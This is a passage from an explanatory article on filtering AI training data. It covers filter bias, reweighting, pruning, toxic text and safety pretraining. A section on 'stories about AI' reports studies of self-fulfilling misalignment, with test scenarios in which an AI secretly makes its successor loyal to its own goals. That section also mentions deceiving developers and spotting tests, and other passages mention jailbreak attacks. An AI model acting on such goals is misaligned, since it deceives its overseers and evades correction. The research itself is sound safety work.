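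Unlike a blocklist, a toxicity classifier can take the surrounding words into account. But it learns from people's judgements of what is abusive, which differ. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that ratings from the Perspective API, a popular hate speech detector, matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tend to consider African American dialects more toxic. A developer who replaces a blocklist with such a classifier may therefore still remove text in these dialects, though for a different reason. Even when the classifier labels text correctly, removing abusive text can make a model worse at recognising abuse.

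### Filters that reward resemblance to "good" data

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter behind GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using its published description. The filter is a simple classifier that uses short sequences of words to distinguish a reference set (Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit) from a random sample of the web. The rebuilt version did so with 91.7% accuracy. The classifier learns only which words are more common in the reference set, because its training includes no information about whether a text is true or well written.

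The researchers checked the filter's scores against three other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Scores for essays from an English exam depended mainly on the question and had little relation to the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, probably because the second question invites personal stories. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

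To find out whose writing the filter scores highly, researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this because they cover similar subjects everywhere, and researchers can match each school's location to census data. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than those that didn't.

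Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores, though each factor had a modest effect on its own. Scores averaged only 1 point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where house prices were double. Based on the published coefficients for all the factors combined, a school in a fully urban county where 70% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

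The researchers measured differences in scores, not keep rates. How much these differences affect keep rates depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If most school articles score far below it, a difference of a few points has little effect, but if many score close to it, the same difference can determine which schools' articles stay in the corpus.

A more recent practice, which Reflection AI used for Beam, is to sort pages by subject and filter each subject separately. This addresses part of this problem because the filter no longer compares food writing with political writing. But within food writing, a classifier could still score one group's style higher than another's.

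Developers often filter captioned images with CLIP, a model that converts an image and its caption into lists of numbers and scores how closely the two lists match. They drop pairs with low scores, assuming that the caption doesn't describe the image. But a low score can also mean that CLIP has seen few images or captions of that kind. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that when OpenAI's version of CLIP filtered a large public set of captioned images, it was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions. The creators of such datasets had justified the filter by its results on tests such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but these tests can't reveal the loss of images that they don't contain.

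### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI gave the clearest account of a filter's side effects. Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, the company wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images.

OpenAI wrote a definition of each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a first classifier on them. It then improved the classifier by having people label more images. They labelled images that the classifier had flagged, most of which turned out to be harmless, to reduce false alarms. OpenAI also looked for unlabelled images that resembled the classifier's known misses and had people label those to find more misses.

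OpenAI set the threshold to miss as little as possible, even if the filter then removed many acceptable images. It reasoned that teaching a model something new through further training is much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy. That amounts to more than 2.5 million wrongly removed images for every 100 million in the dataset.

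OpenAI then trained paired versions of GLIDE, an earlier and similar image generator, with and without the filter for sex and violence. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but the filter also changed how the model depicted chief executives. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two possible causes of the lower keep rate for women. The dataset may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove a larger share of the images of women. The classifier may also make biased errors, flagging a picture of a woman when it would pass a similar picture of a man.

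To measure the effect on a larger scale, OpenAI counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. The captions provided a separate check because the filter used only the images. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, women's share of those mentions would have fallen from 50% to 47.8%.

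This change seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have affected women more in some settings than in others, which a count of a single word averages out. The model may also exaggerate imbalances in its training data. OpenAI's published figures don't separate these explanations. A repeat of the check should therefore also count combinations of words, such as "woman" with "office", because a small overall change doesn't prove that the filter did little harm.

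### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its simplest example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. Two thirds of the remaining photos then show cats. Giving each dog photo twice the weight of a cat photo restores the balance.

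In this example, someone has to know that the filter treats cats and dogs differently. With hundreds of millions of images, nobody can list every kind of picture a filter might affect. OpenAI's method avoids the need for such a list by training a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets. The classifier estimates which dataset each image came from.

Suppose that images of a certain kind make up a share *u* of the unfiltered data and a share *f* of the filtered data. Since the classifier receives equally many images from each dataset, the probability that such an image came from the unfiltered one is

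*P* = *u* ÷ (*u* + *f*)

The probability that it came from the filtered one is 1 − *P* = *f* ÷ (*u* + *f*). Dividing the first by the second gives

weight = *P* ÷ (1 − *P*) = *u* ÷ *f*

The weight is how much each remaining image of a given kind must count to restore that kind's original share. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

For the dogs, *u* is 1/2 and *f* is 1/3, so *P* is 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For the cats, *f* is 2/3 and the weight is 0.75. A dog photo again counts twice as much as a cat photo.

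The result is the same weight that Cortes and colleagues derived, the overall keep rate divided by the keep rate for that kind of item. OpenAI's filter kept about 95% of all images, so a weight of 4 means it kept about 24% of images like that one. The classifier estimates these ratios without anyone having to define the kinds of image or know their keep rates.

The second classifier must be fairly weak, however. A very powerful one could learn the filter's rule and predict whether each image had passed. All the images left for training have passed, so they would all get the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. A weaker classifier can recognize only that an image belongs to a broad category from which the filter removed many images, such as women at the beach, so it gives extra weight to the images that remain in that category. OpenAI used a linear classifier on top of a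 small CLIP model.

The company trained its filtered model further with the new weights. On the prompts where it had found bias, the model came much closer to the unfiltered one. When OpenAI recalculated the word counts with the weights, "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequencies. (Its post lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which one ended up slightly more common.)

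Reweighting can only correct imbalances that the filter introduced. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women as chief executives, so a perfect correction would still leave that imbalance. Reweighting also can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely, such as pictures of women giving birth.

Developers can also change the filter itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

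DALL·E 3 tended to show people who were white, young and female when a request didn't specify these traits. OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a wider range of people. Early versions could still produce sexual images, sometimes in response to innocent requests, especially those involving women, so OpenAI added checks on the finished images. It did not publish a comparison of paired models this time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of either problem came from the looser filters.

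### What a 2026 audit found

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied several filters at once. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 web crawl and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. For named people, they looked up gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database.

They ran the sentences through four filters for training data. Two are word lists: Hatebase, which contains slurs, and Shutterstock, the list of mostly sexual words that C4 used. The other two, DOLMA and HateBERT, are classifiers for toxic or abusive text. They also tested three guardrails, which are classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of a finished system. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each filter or guardrail flagged.

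| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (word list) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shutterstock (word list) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| DOLMA (classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

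Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures don't support this for the filters. Only the Shutterstock list flagged sentences about transgender people much more often than sentences about cisgender people. Hatebase flagged them less often, and the two classifiers showed little difference. The evidence is more consistent for the guardrails, all three of which flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often.

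The researchers calculated these percentages only from sentences that, by their account, at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how often the systems flag ordinary text. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 10,000 about cisgender people. If the word list flags 77 of those 100 and 97 of those 200, its rates within the flagged sentences are 77% and 48.5%, almost exactly as in the table. But its rates across all the sentences are 0.77% and 0.97%, so the order is reversed. The audit doesn't show that such a reversal happened, but its design can't rule one out.

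The published numbers don't quite fit the description of the sample either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. Some sentences about cisgender people must have entered the sample in another way, and they lower the cisgender rates. Without them, the word list's cisgender rate would be at least 62.7%, which would narrow the gap between the two groups unless the same correction also raised the transgender rate.

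The audit's most striking result is that the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention people from Central America. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of them. Stranisci and colleagues don't give a cause or the number of sentences. There must have been more than 400, since Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, so a few odd sentences can't explain the high rates.

A few websites could still account for this pattern. The United Nations' definition of Central America, which the researchers used, includes Mexico, and pornographic sites often sort their content by nationality. Hundreds of near-identical lines from such sites would explain why a list of sexual words flags almost everything while DOLMA flags only 8.1%. The statistical tests would not reveal this repetition, because the confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent. This explanation is a guess, but until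 someone reads the sentences, the figure is poor evidence that filters discriminate against Central Americans.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. For example, DOLMA flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart.

These shares probably exaggerate how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to be borderline. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but they chose to keep most sentences, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a sentence should stay also depends on values. One student gave the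 visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, but a developer who wants to exclude all sexual advertising would consider its removal correct.

The audit also found that the filters missed text they were supposed to remove. MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning that all four filters had let through. The filters also let through an advertisement for webcam sex shows that every guardrail flagged. A developer who uses a word list can therefore lose a good deal of harmless text and still train on much of what the list was supposed to remove.

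### Dropping easy or hard examples to save computing

Some developers remove data that is neither harmful nor poor because they think the model can learn as much without it. The simplest case is removing near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's training images. Some differed in ways that matter, such as pictures of the same clock at different times, so OpenAI worried that removing them would make the model worse. It trained one model with the near-duplicates and one without, and human judges slightly preferred the one without. In a test with 50,000 prompts, that model also no longer copied its training images.

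Other methods score each example for difficulty. One counts how often a model learns an example during training and then gets it wrong again. Another measures the model's error on each example after brief training. *Beyond neural scaling laws* finds that it is better to drop the easy examples when there is plenty of data, since the model will learn the basics anyway, but better to drop the hard ones when there is little data, since they would interfere with learning the basics.

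Removing some training images can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. A model trained on all of ImageNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 90.8% of test images. After the researchers removed the 20% of images that their method rated easiest, the figure was 90.5%, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Removing 20% at random lowered it to 89.9%.

But every scoring method they tried made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy. In some classes nearly all images are easy and in others nearly all are hard, so a single cut-off for the whole dataset removes far more from some classes than from others. The researchers fixed this by making every class keep at least half as many images as it would have kept if all classes had shrunk equally. They then compared accuracy class by class and found only a very small loss, mainly in the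 classes that had been hardest to begin with.

A later paper, *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024), gives more cause for concern. It tested several scoring methods on standard image datasets and measured accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, had arguably the best average in some tests but did very badly on the worst class. When it cut CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely. The model had low accuracy on most of these classes even when trained on all the data. The average stayed high because the model did well on the easier classes that remained.

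An earlier study by Pote and colleagues found that one of these methods improved performance on the weakest classes. The two results are compatible because that improvement appeared when 80 to 90% of the data remained, while the severe damage came from heavier pruning. Vysogorets and colleagues also saw slight gains over the full dataset from several methods.

Their own method sets a quota for each class according to how often a first model gets it wrong:

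keep rate of a class = overall keep rate × error rate of that class ÷ average error rate

Suppose a developer wants to keep half of a dataset with two equally large classes, and the first model gets 10% of one class wrong and 30% of the other. The average error is 20%, so the developer keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the formula gives a class more than 100%, the developer keeps all of it and divides the surplus among the others.

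Within each class, the method removes examples at random. The researchers explain why with a simplified case in which a model separates two classes by a single cut-off on one measurement. One class is harder because it varies twice as much as the other. A model that minimises total error gets 4.8% of the easier class wrong and 12.1% of the harder one. Randomly cutting the easier class to half the size of the harder one moves the cut-off and makes both error rates 9.1%. Removing the most typical examples also takes more from the easier class, but those examples lie far from the cut-off, so the cut-off hardly moves and the harder class's error rate barely improves.

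Making error rates equal raises the average error, from about 8.5% to 9.1% in this simplified case. On CIFAR-100, removing half the data by quota raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by almost 6 points, compared with training on all the data. That may well be worthwhile if the worst class is a dangerous skin condition, but probably not if it is a breed of dog.

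Both remedies, a minimum and a quota, require labels showing which examples belong to each group, and web text has no such labels. *Beyond neural scaling laws* suggests that developers could balance clusters of similar examples that a computer finds automatically. In its tests, however, some ImageNet classes matched clusters well while others were spread across many, so a minimum for each cluster would not reliably protect a group without a matching cluster.

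## Removing toxic text and stories of AI misbehaviour

Even if a toxicity filter never removed harmless text, developers would still have to choose between removing abusive text so that the model doesn't learn to write it and keeping it so that the model learns what abuse is. They face the same choice with stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, which a model might imitate.

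The argument for removing toxic text is that a language model trained on fewer insults should write fewer of them. The model learns to predict the next word, and the probability it gives an insult depends on how often insults followed similar words in its training data.

The argument against removal concerns how a model stores concepts. As it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in them. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps more with the others. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

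entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| among all other concepts *j*

where *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or is its exact opposite. Suppose that a model's direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with its direction for slang. A detector that relies on the toxicity direction will then confuse the two, and pushing the model away from toxicity will also push it away from slang.

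Li and colleagues first tested this idea on a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. Average entanglement in such a model can't fall below √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8 for common patterns. Patterns the researchers made rare were more entangled, but their entanglement approached that of the common patterns as the researchers added examples. This supports the proposed mechanism, but doesn't show how much the effect matters in a real language model.

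### What toxicity filters gain and lose

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used the Perspective API to further filter C4, the web corpus with the blocklist, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each opening, taken from a web text. After toxic openings, a model trained on C4 without the extra filtering wrote at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, and the model trained on the most heavily filtered data did so 41% of the time. After harmless openings, the figures were 44% and 17%.

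Checking the output worked even better. The researchers let the model without the extra filter write up to four versions of each continuation, and a classifier chose the first acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. This reduced the two rates to 31% and 5% without removing any training data. Combining both methods reduced them to 8% and 1%.

Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but often disagreed when the Perspective API still scored an output as toxic. The methods also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with several detoxification techniques and traced it to misleading correlations in the data that toxicity classifiers learn from. For example, words such as "gay" are more common in the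 toxic examples. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem simply by applying the classifier to the output instead of the training data.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering training data affects a model's ability to detect toxic text. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently prepared data, then fine-tuned them to recognise offensive or hateful text. On a corpus called the Pile, their strictest toxicity filter kept 60% of the data and reduced toxic output by an average of 31% across three tests, but the average detection score on four test sets fell from 88.6 to 86.2.

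Longpre and colleagues also tried an "inverse filter" that removed the least toxic 8% of C4. The score for detecting toxic text rose from 88.9 to 90.1, the best result of any toxicity filter they tried, but toxic output rose by 16%. The inverse filter also improved answers to questions unrelated to toxicity by an average of 1.7%, while the strictest ordinary filter made them 2.7% worse. They note that the ordinary filter left less data to learn from. But the inverse filter removed data too, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

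Cutting toxic output by a third is worth losing two or three points in detection, especially if another model does the moderation. But every model in this comparison had been trained on labelled examples of abuse before the test. The loss may well be larger for a model that has to recognise abuse without that training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Many developers no longer rely on filtering alone. Reflection AI, for instance, followed its filtering with safety training. It trained a separate model on safety data, starting from the same pretrained model as Beam, and used it as one of Beam's two teachers. Such developers care how toxic the model is after this later training, and Li and colleagues argue that including some toxic text in pretraining can make it less toxic at that stage.

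The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Fixing the amount of C4 text meant that a loss of clean text couldn't affect the results. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the researchers trained each version twice.

They tested whether the model had a clearer concept of toxicity by training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the model's internal numbers. They trained one probe for each attention head, a small component of the model. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none. But more of the heads had very accurate probes, and Li and colleagues' method for controlling the model needs only the best heads.

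This method, inference-time intervention, shifts the numbers in 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers also tested common fine-tuning methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The last column gives the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment damages the model's general ability.

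| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
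| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as expected from the simple argument for filtering. When both were steered at the same strength, the 4chan model was less toxic. That comparison is somewhat unfair because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison uses treatments that do about the same damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

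The DPO results are better evidence, because toxicity fell much further on both sets of prompts with almost no difference in prediction error. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, benefited much less. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with 10% toxic data scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, compared with 39.3 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using software that searches for text that makes a model comply. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with toxic data. With only 200 requests, chance could explain that difference.

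These results don't show that developers should switch off their toxicity filters. Training data that is 10% 4chan is far more toxic than most web corpora. Welbl and colleagues report that about 0.6% of C4's documents were toxic by the Perspective API's measure, as were 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Steered models also became more toxic again once 4chan's share passed 10%. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

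The effect may also shrink as training data grows. These models learned from 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Beam's training data. Trillions of tokens will probably include a great deal of abuse that the filter missed, so a model trained on them may learn the concept anyway.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page but change how the page presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them in several ways:

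- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why.
- Those dialogues also became articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which the researchers call moral education.
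- In a further step, the researchers inserted a special warning marker at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, it considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers then gave all the models the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, after which every model refused most harmful requests, regardless of its pretraining data. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can weaken a model's safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this step.

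| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Li and colleagues' findings, but the difference is only five points, and keeping only the safest pages also removed a lot of ordinary information.

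The much larger improvements further down the table are weaker evidence that exposure to bad text helps than they may seem. Refusals and moral education give the model examples of good behaviour, so it may have improved by practising refusals rather than by understanding harm better. The marker is stronger evidence, since it works only if the model has learned to associate it with unsafe text. It also worked much better when it was in the pretraining data. About 8% of harmful requests then succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

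*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, compared models that received the rewritten text, refusals and markers from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. The model that never received them was trained only on safe text, and it was the least safe before any fine-tuning. It also got only 6.0% of answers right on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten text from the start. The experiment shows that removing harmful text is worse than rewriting it, but it can't show whether removing it is worse than leaving it alone, because no model in the comparison learned from the raw data.

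Sam and colleagues also used probes, which separated safe from harmful text more cleanly the earlier the new material appeared in pretraining. But when the models generated text in the ordinary way, the safest before fine-tuning were those that got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Models given the material from the beginning were safest only when they used the warning marker to choose their words. A clear internal concept of harm therefore helps a method that uses it, but doesn't make a model safe by itself.

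### Image models trained without unsafe images

The most careful measurement of how the amount of bad data affects output comes from a study of image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of up to about 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. They tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce an unsafe image.

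| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images in output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing the unsafe images reduced unsafe output with no measurable loss of image quality. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every version produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so ordinary users would hardly notice the filter's effect.

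In Friedrich and colleagues' study, filtering the original data reduced unsafe output on adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth. They say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from these prompts, but that figure compares the clean data with the 5% version, to which they had added extra copies of unsafe images.

Unsafe images missed by the filter were not the main cause of the remaining 16.6%. The researchers built a stricter set, keeping only images that four separate classifiers all judged safe, and the model trained on it still produced 13.6% unsafe images. Training on photographs and other real web images instead of the original synthetic ones raised the figure to 23.1%. The likely explanation is that the model can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings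 reduced the rate to 9.6%, a bigger improvement than filtering the images had made.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers considered safe. Unsafe output rose for every model, including the one trained on no unsafe images, where it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the one whose training images were 9.6% unsafe, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic images of all kinds, including unsafe ones.

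### Why the results differ

Filtering made Friedrich and colleagues' image models safer both before and after fine-tuning, but it made Maini and colleagues' language models slightly less safe. This may be because the tests required different abilities. A language model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a poor concept of harm makes it less safe. The image generators had no training in refusal and produced whatever they could, so knowing less about unsafe images could only make them safer.

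The filters also differed in how much they removed. Friedrich and colleagues took out 1.2% of the images. Maini and colleagues dropped every page with any score above 0, and the lynching example suggests that this included serious material about history. A narrower filter might not have had the same effect.

The results of Longpre, Welbl and Li are easier to reconcile, because all three found that models trained on less toxic text write less of it. Li and colleagues found an advantage to toxic data only when they steered or fine-tuned the models. The studies also used different measures. The Perspective API rates a rude sentence as toxic but would probably not flag polite instructions for fraud, which Maini and colleagues did test for.

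Model size explains little of the disagreement, since all these models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, except for a 3.6-billion-parameter image model that gave nearly the same results as the smaller image model. But all of them are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so these numbers may not hold for those models.

The case for filtering is strongest for a model that people will use without further safety training or checks on its output. A model that has to moderate abuse or refuse requests probably needs to have seen some harmful text, preferably with labels or context. None of this evidence concerns technical knowledge such as weapons-related science, where the filter is meant to keep the model ignorant.

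### Stories about AI

Training data also includes a lot of text about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Developers usually tell a chatbot in its instructions that it is an AI assistant. If most AIs in its training data behave badly, the chatbot may predict that an AI assistant would too, and behave badly itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting on goals that conflict with the developers' goals.

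Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web documents, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of text the same.

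Two other models were trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

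| Text about AI in training | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Original text plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Original text plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. A model with both changes did about as well as one with the good examples alone, so filtering added little. Developers can therefore add good examples instead of finding and removing nearly a tenth of their documents.

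The 45% baseline is close to the 50% that random choice would give, so the model trained on the original text may not have had much of a preference either way. The fall to 31% after filtering is still evidence that the original text made the misaligned choice more likely, but the 45% is not enough to conclude that ordinary web text inclines models to deceive people.

The differences persisted after all the models received the same fine-tuning, which included some safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the original text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on only the original text. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxic text, later training may more easily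 correct behaviour the model already represents well. Adding such stories is still risky, because some models that received them late in pretraining remained more misaligned after fine-tuning.

Good examples also worked when added late. Adding them only in the last 1% of the training before fine-tuning gave the finished model a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

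The models' average score across seven standard ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were present throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Tice and colleagues describe the drop as minor, but scores fell by 11 points on two of the tests, one of school science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. They couldn't afford to train each model several times, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

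The main weakness is the test, in which the model chose between two written options. This is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools, and the added documents had described the right choice in thousands of similar situations. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

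Tice and colleagues worry that a model trained only on filtered text would understand the risks of AI less well. It would have read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it would probably know little about why deceiving its developers could do harm. Many of their examples of good behaviour describe an AI that considers a harmful action but decides against it, and a blocklist for AI misbehaviour would probably remove those too. They compare this with evidence that bad examples do less damage when a prompt explains them.

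There is still a case for removing some writing about AI. Some people would withhold text about how developers train and test models, in case a model uses it to tell when it is being tested. Tice and colleagues suggest that the best approach may sometimes be to add accounts of good behaviour, rewrite accounts of bad behaviour to give them context, and remove only the most harmful material.

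## Removing dangerous scientific knowledge

A developer who filters out weapons-related science wants the model to lack that knowledge, but much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmful and beneficial uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccines, which require some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. A filter can therefore fail by leaving dangerous knowledge in the model or by removing knowledge that other people need.

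The gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model without those screens, and the company can't recall the copies.

### A cheap blocklist, then a classifier

EleutherAI designed the filter for its *Deep Ignorance* models to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Running a good classifier on hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so the filter has two stages:

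1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and these terms became a blocklist. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need a second look, so they stayed.
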